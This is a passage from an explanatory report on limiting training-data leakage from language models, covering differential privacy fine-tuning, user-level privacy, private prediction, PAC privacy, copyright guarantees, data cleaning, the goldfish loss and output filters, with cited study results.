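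Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern for darker-skinned faces in a gender classifier and for tweets in African-American English. Their privately trained language model used a smaller vocabulary and favoured very common words. Feldman's theory predicts such gaps even for an ideal private method. In one of his examples, a limit on memorisation equivalent to ε = 1.8 lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for a group with 50,000 examples and by 3.5 points for an otherwise identical group with 10,000.

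Privately trained models also do worse on rare cases within a group. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved that a simple two-layer network trained with DP-SGD has a much higher error on atypical examples than on the data as a whole, and they confirmed this in experiments on small image datasets.

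Better training can narrow the gap between groups. Berrada, De and colleagues (*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, 2023) fine-tuned a pretrained image model on two chest X-ray datasets of 224,000 and 377,000 images, using much larger batches than usual and tuning the amount of noise. At ε = 8, the private models scored 89.2 and 79.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 90.0 and 81.1 without DP. On average, differences in performance between patients of different ages, sexes and races were no larger than in the ordinary models. Berrada and colleagues caution that this result may require each group to have some minimum size.

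Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tried many settings on six datasets at ε = 5. Settings tuned for private training often balanced accuracy and fairness better than settings copied from ordinary training, but they didn't reliably remove the extra gap. This doesn't contradict the result from Berrada and colleagues, who relied on large batches and pretrained models, because Demelius and colleagues trained small networks from scratch with batches of only 256 and 512.

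Equal accuracy is only one kind of fairness. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports that privately trained language models showed less stereotyping in tests that compared the scores the models gave to sentences, but not consistently in tests where they wrote text or answered questions.

### Which losses a developer can repair

Using more compute to train with larger batches helps when the privacy guarantee would allow a model to learn something but the noise interferes. This interference seems to explain part of the unequal losses on digits and X-rays.

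Privately trained models may also fail to learn to write well. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five language models and found that stronger privacy made their output at least 77% shorter and at least 9% less grammatical. In the study by Ramesh and colleagues, articles generated at ε = 8 were only 7–11% shorter than those from the ordinary model. The large difference between the studies suggests that private training need not produce short texts.

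Other losses can be reduced by training on more data. A fact in three records may become learnable if the developer finds another thousand records that mention it. For some tasks, more data can in theory offset the effect of privacy almost entirely. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that in two basic language-learning problems, adding data reduces error as quickly with DP as without it, provided δ is not extremely small.

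If ε is small, more compute or data won't help a model learn a hard-to-guess fact that stays in one record. Copying the record many times would let the model learn the fact, but would also remove the protection. The choice of privacy unit determines which facts this limit affects. If one naturalist has written 200 blog posts about a rare beetle, a model trained with a per-document guarantee has 200 records to learn from. A per-person guarantee treats all the posts as one record, so the model can learn very little about the beetle from them, however many there are.

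Retrieval can supply some of these facts. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt, so the model can use an answer it didn't learn in training. If the collection is public, such as Wikipedia, this doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and even a fact that appears on only one page is available.

Retrieval from a private collection is harder because the training guarantee doesn't cover documents that the software adds to a prompt. A hospital could rely on access control instead of DP, letting the system retrieve a patient's letters only for staff who may already read them. To answer questions from outsiders with DP, the system would have to add noise to its answers, and each answer would use up more of the privacy budget. Ramesh and colleagues did not test retrieval, but they cite Seongho Joo and colleagues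 (2026), who found that this kind of noise also increases false statements.

Retrieval also can't replace skills the model never learned. The model still has to interpret the passage correctly and use it instead of its own wrong guess, and a model trained on little text in a dialect may misinterpret both the question and the passage. VaultGemma is further limited because the question, the retrieved passages and the answer must all fit into 1,024 tokens.

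## Private fine-tuning of an ordinarily pretrained model

A developer can avoid much of VaultGemma's loss of ability by using DP for only part of the training. The developer pretrains a model on public text without DP, or downloads one, and then fine-tunes it on the sensitive data with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee covers only the sensitive data. For example, a company that wants a model for its customers' chat messages can start with one that learned grammar and general knowledge from the web, and use the messages only to teach it what customers ask and how they write.

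*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) gives two reasons for applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning. Private pretraining of a large model may take more compute than a developer has available, and fine-tuning is more likely than pretraining to need private data.

Ordinary pretraining can make a private model much more accurate. The best private model trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, classifies 39.4% of test images correctly at ε = 8 (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022, *Position*). Berrada and colleagues started from a model pretrained on 4 billion web images and reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about the same as the best ordinary model trained only on ImageNet.

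### Why fine-tuning needs less noise

A pretrained model needs only small adjustments, so fine-tuning takes far fewer steps, and each step can use a larger share of the privacy budget. The floor on the noise-batch ratio is √T / (g × N), as given earlier, so cutting a run from 100,000 steps to 200 lowers it by a factor of about 22 for the same ε and number of records.

Private fine-tuning also takes little compute. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, privately fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 80,000 examples of up to 8,192 tokens, in batches of 512. That comes to about 156 steps and at most 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, a twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train VaultGemma.

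Developers usually also reduce the number of parameters that receive noise. The most common way is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a layer's weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B × A.

In the largest layers of Llama 3.2 1B, W is 8,192 × 2,048. With a rank of 8, B is 8,192 × 8 and A is 8 × 2,048, so the software trains 81,920 numbers in each of these layers instead of 16.8 million.

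*PrivMedChat* (2026) points out that the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Each trained entry gets as much noise as before, but there are 205 times fewer entries, so the noise vector is about 14 times shorter. Each example's gradient also takes 205 times less memory, which makes large batches easier.

The gain in quality is smaller than these ratios suggest, because noise does little harm in directions where the loss is flat. In *Privacy Enhanced PEFT*, Kunwar and Gupta (2026) measured the gain by fine-tuning GPT-2 on the Enron emails, a public collection of about 500,000 messages. They compared LoRA with adapters that replace LoRA's two matrices with a chain of smaller arrays and have 7.6 times fewer parameters on average. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. Without DP,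 LoRA did slightly better, at 17.5 compared with 18.1 for the smaller adapters. At ε = 0.5, the smaller adapters did better, at 27.5 compared with 29.3 for LoRA.

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) describes other ways to train few parameters. A developer can train only the model's last layer, or keep all the model's weights fixed and train a "soft prompt", a short series of artificial inputs placed before the user's text.

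### How much of the improvement survives

The JetBrains study *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* tested private fine-tuning on a realistic task, completing code in an editor. JetBrains fine-tuned the Mellum model with LoRA on its internal Kotlin code, then compared a private version with an ordinary one on code that neither was trained on. In the table, overlap measures shared characters and words with the real code, from 0 to 100. The judge score comes from another language model, and the last column measures how many consecutive lines match. Both run from 0 to 1.

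| Mellum version | Overlap | Judge score | Matching lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Ordinary, 8 million examples | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |
| Private, ε ≈ 30, 80,000 examples | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |

The private model kept 92% of the improvement in overlap and 70–73% of the improvement in judge score and matching lines. The paper calls the differences from the ordinary model statistically insignificant, but for judge score and matching lines they are at least six times the margins the paper gives for each score.

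A membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.901 against the ordinary model and 0.606 against the private one. But JetBrains trained the ordinary model on 100 times as many examples and did not train another ordinary model on the private model's 80,000 examples, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from clipping and noise.

The guarantee adds little here, since at ε = 30 one example can change a probability by a factor of about 10^13, which puts no real limit on membership inference. The guarantee still protects a long random secret, such as a 128-bit access key that appears in only one example. An attacker guessing blindly would find the key with a probability of about 3 × 10^-39, and the guarantee limits an attacker who uses the model to at most 3 × 10^-26, plus δ.

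How much of the improvement private training preserves also depends on the task. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a private model kept most of the gain in mathematics but less than half of the gain in everyday knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning taught GPT-J few new facts. Private fine-tuning seems to work best when it draws out skills the model mostly has already. Even then, it lowers performance. *DP-SelFT* (2026) notes that earlier work with LoRA reported losses of several points on GLUE, a standard set of English comprehension tests.

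### Protecting a person instead of an example

All these guarantees cover single examples or prompts. In the Enron emails, half of the senders wrote two emails or fewer, but one wrote 5,049. A guarantee that covers only single emails gives that sender almost no protection.

Developers have two main ways to protect everything a person contributed. With example sampling, they keep at most G examples from each person and run ordinary DP-SGD with extra noise. With user sampling, they change the training step itself:

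1. Pick a batch of people at random.
2. For each person, take up to G of their examples and average the gradients.
3. Clip each person's average gradient to length C.
4. Add up the clipped averages, add noise, and divide by the expected number of people.

Removing a person then changes the sum by at most C, so the usual privacy accountant works with people in place of examples.

Example sampling needs a different calculation. Until recently, developers relied on general group privacy, which greatly overstates the leakage. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact calculation. In the earlier picture, an attacker gets one noisy reading per step, centred on either 0 or 1. When each person has G examples, the centre can be any whole number from 0 to G, depending on how many of the target's examples the batch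 includes. A batch rarely includes many of them, so ε grows almost in proportion to G, rather than exponentially as in the older calculation. Ganesh and Charles say earlier work added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary.

Even with this correction, user sampling usually gives a better model, because a person's examples differ from one another. If the gradients of 16 examples point in unrelated directions, their average is about a quarter as long as each one. The developer can then lower the clipping limit to a quarter of its original value without clipping away more of the gradient, which also cuts the noise to a quarter. If the 16 examples are nearly identical, averaging doesn't give this benefit.

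With a fixed amount of compute, a developer has to choose between more people per batch and more examples from each. Charles and colleagues suggest starting small and repeatedly doubling whichever reduces the noise more. On posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, the best choice at ε = 4 was to take one example per person until the batch had 512 people, and only then to take more from each. For about the same compute, 64 examples from each of 4,096 people gave a lower loss than 256 from each of 1,000, a common choice in earlier work. With example sampling, a good value of G was the median number of examples per person.

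They tested both methods on a 350-million-parameter model with posts from 342,477 Stack Overflow users and with news articles from 8,759 websites, treating each website as a person. Both methods improved on the pretrained model. User sampling did at least as well as the other method in every test on Stack Overflow and in many of the tests on news. The paper says that user sampling has its greatest advantage at low ε, but the later summary by Ganesh and Charles lists low ε among the exceptions on the news data. The values of ε are somewhat optimistic because the researchers shuffled the data but calculated ε as if they had sampled it randomly, and for the news data they assumed ten times as many websites as they had.

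In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) show more directly how much this protection reduces model performance. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on the Enron emails and on summaries of books. The privacy unit was the sender for the emails and the book for the summaries. The table gives the perplexity with user sampling.

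| Privacy budget | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 35.1 | 27.4 |
| ε = 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| ε = 3 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| ε = 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| No noise | 18.6 | 24.1 |

On the emails, protecting each sender at ε = 8 gave about the same perplexity as Kunwar and Gupta got with LoRA when protecting each email at ε = 0.5. The comparison is rough because the two teams prepared the data differently. Raising ε barely helps on the book summaries, probably because that dataset covers only about 180 books, while the email dataset has about 18,000 senders.

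In theory, too, adding people helps more than adding examples per person. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proved for several learning problems that the error due to privacy is inversely proportional to the number of people and to the square root of the number of examples per person. Doubling the number of people therefore reduces this error as much as quadrupling the number of examples from each.

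Some of the theory assumes that people are more alike than they are. Chua and colleagues examined an algorithm with the best proven error, which can add less noise when most people's average gradients are close together. In most settings, it needed less noise than ordinary user sampling only if the distance between these gradients was at most a tenth of the clipping limit. In their data, the typical distance was about equal to the clipping limit.

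According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, limiting each person's contribution is harder when an example belongs to several people. For instance, one email may count towards the limits of its sender and all its recipients.

### Private synthetic data

A developer can privately fine-tune a generator, a language model that writes imitations of the sensitive records, and then train the model it wants to use on those imitations. A hospital might fine-tune a generator on 100,000 patient letters at ε = 4 and have it write a million artificial letters. The hospital could then train one model on the artificial letters to sort letters by urgency and another to summarise them, using ordinary software with no clipping or noise.

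The original guarantee covers all of this because the artificial letters depend on the real ones only through the generator, so anything the hospital does with them is post-processing. It can generate more letters, train more models or publish the whole collection, and ε stays at 4. Its engineers can also read the artificial letters to find mistakes without seeing patients' records.

The guarantee doesn't cover later steps that use the real data again. If the hospital keeps only the artificial letters that most resemble real ones, or uses real letters to choose between two sorting models, those comparisons can leak information too. The hospital has to add noise to them and count them against the privacy budget.

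To protect whole patients instead of single letters, *How to DP-fy Your Data* suggests capping the number of examples from each person before training. With a cap of one, any method that protects examples also protects people, but the hospital has to discard most of the letters from its most frequent patients.

Synthetic data also lacks whatever the generator failed to learn. A rare disease that appears in one real letter will probably be missing from the artificial ones, and models trained on them will handle it badly. The generator's false statements and poor writing also carry over to those models. For a single well-defined task, private fine-tuning avoids the extra stage of generating data. Synthetic data is more useful when the developer expects to train many models or doesn't yet know which ones it will need.

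### Where private fine-tuning is in use

The best-documented use is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses small language models to suggest the next word and correct typing errors. Google pretrains each model on public web text, then fine-tunes it on what people type. The fine-tuning uses federated learning, in which each phone computes updates from its own text and sends those instead of the text. The differential privacy guarantee covers all the text that one person's phone uses for training.

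*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) lists more than 30 privately trained on-device language models, in over 15 countries, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10^-10. In tests with users, the models either did better than Google's older non-neural models or did about as well as earlier models without DP. The first, for Spanish in Spain, had an ε of 8.9 in 2022, and later versions had an ε of 5.37 and then 3.42.

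The model for Portuguese in Brazil has one of the strongest guarantees, with ε = 0.994. Google used correlated noise and collected updates from more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds, but let each phone take part at most twice. This combination of large rounds and limited participation is possible only where the language has a very large number of users. Each ε covers only one training run, so a person whose phone helps train several successive models has a weaker guarantee overall.

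Google has since moved the training off the phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it. Only a trusted execution environment (TEE) can decrypt the data. A TEE is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory hidden from the computer's owner and can prove to outsiders what code it is running. Google records the permitted programs in a public log, so outsiders can check how they add noise.

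Having all the data in one place also reduces the noise needed. In the old system, a phone could take part only when it was charging, on Wi-Fi and not busy, so some phones took part often and others never did. The new system uses every upload equally often and spaces out the repeats. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this reduced the maximum number of times any phone contributed from 8 to 3, and the noise multiplier needed for the same privacy guarantee from 9.54 to 5.16.

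Daly and colleagues report the privacy budget in zero-concentrated DP, as 0.215 for the new English model and 0.641 for the model it was tested against. These convert to ε values of about 4.3 and 7.8 at δ = 10^-10, using a standard conversion that also gives the published ε of 8.9 for the first Spanish model. In a test with 3.5 million phones per group, people typed equally fast with both models and corrected the suggestions about equally often. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

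These models are all tiny. The largest that Google has trained in the new system has 10 million parameters. Free software is available for larger models, but few deployments have been published. JetBrains used Meta's Opacus for its four-billion-parameter model but did not put the result into a product. Google released version 1.0 of JAX Privacy, the library behind VaultGemma, in November 2025, as reported in eWEEK's *Google Unveils JAX-Privacy 1.0 for Private AI Training* (2025). In the talk mentioned earlier, Sinha presented the library as a tool for businesses to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data.

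### Objections to public pretraining

Tramèr and colleagues argue that private fine-tuning may not be enough to justify calling a model private. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. Someone types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model gives the correct number. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 memorised his number during pretraining, after he had posted it online alongside some technical documents. The company could truthfully say that its guarantee covered only the customers' messages, but this probably wouldn't satisfy Peter W.

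Some people whose information appears in web data never chose to publish it. GPT-2's training data included a transcript of a political discussion whose participants probably didn't know they were being recorded. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can add to the harm done by the original posting, because it can bring such details to many people who would never have found the page.

A developer can partly meet this objection by stating exactly which data the guarantee covers, as Sinha does by describing the goal as protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset. Pretraining on curated text, or on text whose authors agreed to this use, would reduce the risk itself. Starting from a privately pretrained model such as VaultGemma would also reduce it and would provide a guarantee at both stages. However, that starting model would be much weaker, and a phone number that appears on hundreds of pages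 would still be at risk.

Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the usual tests measure how well private fine-tuning works on sensitive data. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and privately fine-tune on CIFAR-10, but every category in CIFAR-10 is also in ImageNet. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without training on it, which amounts to ε = 0. Sensitive data may look much less like the web. On a set of medical images called PCam, another model pretrained on web data scored 59.6% without fine-tuning, a little better than guessing.

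Later evidence is mixed. Berrada and colleagues' private chest X-ray models came within two points of ordinary ones. In a revised version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that public pretraining can help with medical data, but point out that nobody trained a private model from scratch for comparison. Charles and colleagues removed near-duplicates of their fine-tuning data from the pretraining data, along with every page from Stack Overflow or from the news articles' web addresses, and private fine-tuning still helped. They note that overlap can also make private fine-tuning look less useful than it is, because a model that has already seen the data has less left to learn. GPT-J, however, failed to learn about new AI topics, which fits the critique's prediction for knowledge missing from the web.

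The last objection is that public pretraining works best with models too large for a phone or laptop. People then have to send their private text to a company's servers to train the model and to use it. DP limits what the finished model reveals, but it doesn't hide the text from whoever runs the servers. A smaller model could run on the user's own device, but might need weaker privacy during training to perform well enough.

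Small models have improved since 2022, which makes running them locally more practical. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can also hide data from the company that runs the servers. Tramèr and colleagues thought TEEs were unlikely to handle models with billions of parameters. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), full protection across the main processor and the GPU is now available, but only on the newest machines, such as those with Nvidia's B200.

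A malicious insider could also get around the DP guarantee by using side channels, which are indirect signs of what a protected program is doing. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026), the developers of Google's platform identify several side channels and show how extra noise can reduce the leakage from two of them. The platform's open-source library already includes one of the fixes.

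## Other ways to limit leakage, with weaker guarantees or none

All the methods so far clip gradients and add noise during training, including the less demanding variants that use a very large ε or produce private synthetic data. Other methods leave most of the training process unchanged. Some come with a proof, but it covers less than DP-SGD's. For the rest, developers can only test how much training text the model still reproduces.

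### Private prediction

If users can reach a model only through a company's servers, the company can add noise to the model's answers instead of protecting its weights. Researchers call this private prediction. The best-known design, PATE, splits the private data into separate parts and trains one model on each. The models vote on every question, and PATE adds noise to the vote counts and returns the answer with the highest noisy count.

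Suppose a hospital trains 100 models, each on a different 1% of its letters, to sort new letters by urgency. For one new letter, 90 models output the label "urgent" and 10 output "routine". Removing one training letter affects only one model, so at worst the counts become 89 and 11. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count hides that change and almost never alters which label has the higher count. This procedure satisfies the ordinary definition of DP and works with any training method.

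However, every answer uses up some of the privacy budget. The gap used earlier to measure DP-SGD's leakage is about 0.14 for one answer, 1.4 for a hundred, and 14 for 10,000, which is no protection. A later version of PATE uses less of the budget when the models agree strongly, and declines to answer when they don't. The hospital can also use its budget to label public examples and train a "student" model on the labels. The student can then answer any number of questions.

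Generating text uses up the privacy budget faster, because each token is a separate answer. PMixED, a private prediction method for language models, moves each model's predictions towards those of a public model and then averages them. The more tokens a fixed budget must cover, the closer the predictions must move to the public model's, until the private data has little effect on them. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) note in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* that private prediction has seen little use and often does worse than releasing a privately trained model.

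### PAC privacy

DP has to hide the largest change that any possible record could cause, even if no real record causes a change nearly that large. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022), short for "probably approximately correct" privacy, instead sets the noise according to how much the output actually varies. In the usual version, the developer draws the training set at random from a larger pool, so that each record has a 50% chance of being in it. The attacker may know every record in the pool and tries to work out which ones the developer used.

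The guarantee limits the mutual information between the choice of training set and the output. Let B be this limit in nats, p₀ the attacker's chance of success without seeing the output, and p the chance after seeing it. Then

p × ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)) ≤ B.

For membership inference, p₀ is 50%. With a budget of B = 0.25, an attack can be right at most 83.8% of the time, and with B = 2^-10 (about 0.001), it can be right at most 52.2% of the time. The same inequality applies to any other attack on the choice of training set, with a different p₀.

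To meet the budget, the developer runs the procedure on many possible training sets and measures how much the output varies. If the output is a single number with standard deviation s, noise with a standard deviation of s/√(2B) is enough. For B = 2^-10, that is about 23 times s. If every training set gives the same output, the developer doesn't need to add noise.

A model's weights can change a lot from one training set to another while its predictions stay almost the same, so Zhu and colleagues applied PAC privacy to predictions. An attacker can combine many answers, so their software tracks what an attacker could have inferred so far and adjusts the noise to match. The total leakage is then at most the sum of the budgets for each answer. With a budget of 2^-32 nats per answer, their system classified 87.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. After a million answers, no membership inference attack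 could be right more than 51.08% of the time. They also used private predictions to label 210,000 public images and trained a student model on them. The student reached 91.9% accuracy and can be released under the same kind of guarantee.

Zhu and colleagues compare the 51.08% limit with DP at ε = 0.04, which makes their method look stronger than it is. At ε = 0.04, no outcome can change an attacker's odds by more than about 4% (apart from δ), while PAC privacy limits only the attacker's average success rate. By the average-case calculation given earlier, the best attack on a model with VaultGemma's settings would also be right about 51% of the time, even though VaultGemma's ε is 2. PAC privacy's guarantee also holds only if the developer chooses the training set at random, which in this version leaves half of the data unused.

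### PAC privacy for generated text

In September 2026, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, extended the method to text. They arranged 2,064 records, nearly all of them Wikipedia articles, into 128 overlapping sets called worlds, with each record in exactly 64 of them. They fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with LoRA separately on each world, then secretly picked one world at random as the real one. To produce a token, the software does the following:

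1. The public GPT-2 lists its 200 most likely next tokens.
2. Each of the 128 fine-tuned models votes for one of them.
3. The software adds noise to the real world's vote. The amount depends on how much the models disagree, and is zero if they all agree.
4. It outputs whichever token has the highest score, out of those that received a vote.

All 128 models agreed at 83% of positions. The table shows how often each system predicted the next token of unseen articles correctly.

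| System | Correct next tokens |
|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 38.2% |
| One model fine-tuned on all the articles, no privacy | 43.9% |
| 128 worlds, no noise | 42.8% |
| 128 worlds, 2^-32 nats per token | 42.4% |

The private system kept 74% of the gain from fine-tuning and lost the rest mostly because each model was trained on half of the data. The limit on membership inference after a million tokens is again 51.08%. Running 128 models made generation five times slower, and training them took roughly 64 times as much compute as fine-tuning one model on all of the data.

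Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared their method with PMixED, setting both so that membership inference could be right at most 73% of the time. Their method kept 98% of the improvement its models offered without noise. PMixED kept at most 56% when the privacy budget had to cover 100 tokens, and at most 3% when it had to cover a million tokens. But PMixED gives the stronger DP guarantee. The small dataset also limited it to 32 shards, whereas its developers used 80.

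PAC privacy hides whether a record was in the real world, but not what the record contains. To test this, the researchers forced the 64 models whose worlds included a test record to vote for a secret token from it. With a tight budget, the system output that token about half the time whether or not the real world included the record, so an attacker could learn the secret but nothing about membership. A phone number that appears in one email might leak in the same way. DP at a low ε would make this very unlikely, because it keeps the output probabilities close to those of a system that never trained on that email, whereas under PAC privacy half of the models always train on it.

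### Fisher information loss

Fisher information loss, proposed by Awni Hannun and colleagues in 2021, measures how precisely an attacker could estimate a detail of one record. Suppose a hospital publishes a model after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to one of its parameters, and raising a patient's recorded age by one year would shift that parameter by 0.01. The loss for that patient's age is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. By the Cramér–Rao bound, any estimate of the age that is right on average has a standard deviation of at least 1/0.1 = 10 years. For an unusual patient whose age shifts the parameter by 0.1 per year, the minimum is one year.

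A single ε would hide this difference between the two patients. With separate figures, the hospital can find the most exposed records and give them less weight in training. But the figures depend on the private data, so publishing them could reveal who is unusual. The bound doesn't cover attackers who combine the output with a good prior guess, because their estimates are biased towards that guess. Calculating the loss requires knowing how each record affects the finished model, which is easiest for simple models. Hannun and colleagues tested the method on linear and logistic regression.

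### Near access-freeness

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes a guarantee against copying. For each copyrighted work, it compares the model with a "safe" model trained without that work. The model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt, its probability of producing any given output is at most 2^k times the safe model's. A model trained without a novel is extremely unlikely to output a page of it, so if k is small, the real model is unlikely to do so as well.

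One way to build such a model is to split the data in two, with each work in only one part, and train a model on each part without adding noise. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If one model has memorised a page and gives it a probability of 90%, but the other gives it 10^-40, the page gets 10^-40 before rescaling.

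Rescaling can undo the protection. If half of the two models' probability overlaps, rescaling doubles every result and k is 1. If they hardly overlap, k is very large and the combined model can output the memorised page again. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model built this way can copy a work verbatim when the prompt contains only the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. A user can also recover text from a near access-free model a few bits at a time with many prompts. The first proof uses a training method designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice.

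Each work, along with any quotations and adaptations of it, must also appear in only one part of the data, which is probably impossible to ensure for web text. DP needs similar deduplication to protect against copying. Cohen proves that when the data meet that condition, DP gives a stronger guarantee that also covers users who send many prompts.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, apply the idea to existing models. They paired Llama 3.1 70B with a 1.8-billion-parameter model they had trained only on openly licensed text. For each token, the software blends the two models' predictions, staying as close to Llama's as it can within a budget that limits how far the blend may diverge from the smaller model's. Any unused budget carries over to later tokens. If Llama seems to have memorised the prompt, the software starts with a smaller budget.

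They tested this on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. At settings that removed at least 75% of Llama's copying beyond the safe model's level, 53% of the claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Generation took only 1.1 times as long.

The proven limit is much looser than these results. Suppose each token of a novel has 3 bits of unpredictable content, as measured by the safe model. A budget of 0.1 nats per token, the lowest that He and colleagues tried, limits the probability of reproducing a 200-token passage to about 5%. A budget of 1 nat limits it to 48%, and above about 2 nats the proof gives no limit.

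### Cleaning the training data

Repeated text is the easiest to extract, so developers remove duplicates before training. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing short fingerprints of documents. Near-copies, such as the same news story with different headers and adverts, take a slower search for overlapping passages. Deduplication can cut verbatim memorisation tenfold, according to *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026). The figure is second-hand, and the source is a policy brief that argues against treating models as stores of personal data.

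Deduplication helps least when many different pages mention the same detail. An academic's phone number may appear on a staff page, in a conference programme and on a personal website, none of which are copies of one another. Stout notes that people with such a large online presence are the most at risk.

Developers can also remove personal details directly. OpenAI released a model for this, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. It reads a whole passage at once and marks names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, dates, account numbers and passwords. In its model card, OpenAI (2026) reports that the model found 98% of the personal tokens in a large synthetic benchmark, and that 94% of the tokens it marked were personal.

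It does much worse when the surrounding text gives no clue to what an item is. The next table shows the share of items it found in simple test sentences, with and without a description such as "This is my home landline number" in front of them.

| Item | No description | Description before it |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 89% | 99% |
| Phone numbers | 32% | 92% |
| Passwords and keys | 36% | 71% |
| Addresses | 21% | 41% |

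On synthetic medical and legal questions, the detector found 80% of the personal tokens, but only 41% of the tokens it marked were personal under the dataset's rules. Fine-tuning it on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised both figures to 96%. It also has trouble with unusual formats, and found only 67% of items with digits spelled out as words.

OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymity. Even a perfect version would not remove a story that identifies someone without naming them, such as one about the only dentist in a village. In its announcement, OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work, but does not say whether that work includes cleaning training data.

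The filter uses only 50 million parameters for each token, so running it over 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02% of the compute needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text.

### Skipping tokens with the goldfish loss

With the goldfish loss, the model processes every token in a passage but isn't trained to predict some of them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

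The software has to skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model would learn from one copy what it missed in another. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, therefore choose which tokens to skip by a fixed calculation on the words just before them, so identical wording always leads to the same choice, even on different web pages.

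In their example, a model that predicts each memorised token with 99.9% probability recites 256 tokens correctly 77% of the time. If training skipped a third of those tokens and the model guesses each skipped one correctly with 95% probability, its success rate falls to 1%. For 16 tokens, the rate falls only from 98% to 75%, so short secrets get much less protection.

Hans and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. With ordinary training, it memorised 84 of them word for word. When they skipped a quarter of the tokens, it memorised none, but membership inference still worked almost as well. Models trained this way also learn more slowly from the same text. They caught up when given extra text to replace the skipped tokens, which is about a third more when a quarter are skipped.

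The method also works on larger models. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model was trained on some books 128 times and then reproduced most test passages almost perfectly, scoring above 0.95 (1 is a perfect match). Models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that skipping half of the tokens kept exact reproduction close to the level for unseen text in models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reproduction rose slightly in the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because it had already learned the skipped tokens during earlier, ordinary pretraining.

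The largest models pretrained this way from the start seem to be Apertus, a Swiss open family with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) reports that skipping only 2% of tokens prevented verbatim memorisation without making the models worse. The developers also removed personal data and excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling.

At a rate of 2%, about 36% of 50-token passages would have no skipped tokens. The same would be true of 82% of ten-digit phone numbers if each digit is one token, and an attacker could fill in a single missing digit with at most ten guesses. In Apertus, whether the software skips a token depends on the previous 50 tokens, so changing one word in a copy changes which of the next 50 tokens it skips. A model trained on many slightly different copies could therefore learn the whole passage. Because the goldfish loss targets exact wording, the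 model can also still learn a private fact and state it in other words.

### Output filters and unlearning

An output filter checks text as the model writes it. MemFree, which Daphne Ippolito and colleagues proposed in 2022, rejects any token that would complete a sequence of, for example, ten tokens from a list of protected text. The model then chooses another token and often still produces a near-copy. They also showed that the filter was easy to get around. When they wrote the prompt in a different style, such as all capitals, the model continued the memorised text in that style, and the filter found no match.

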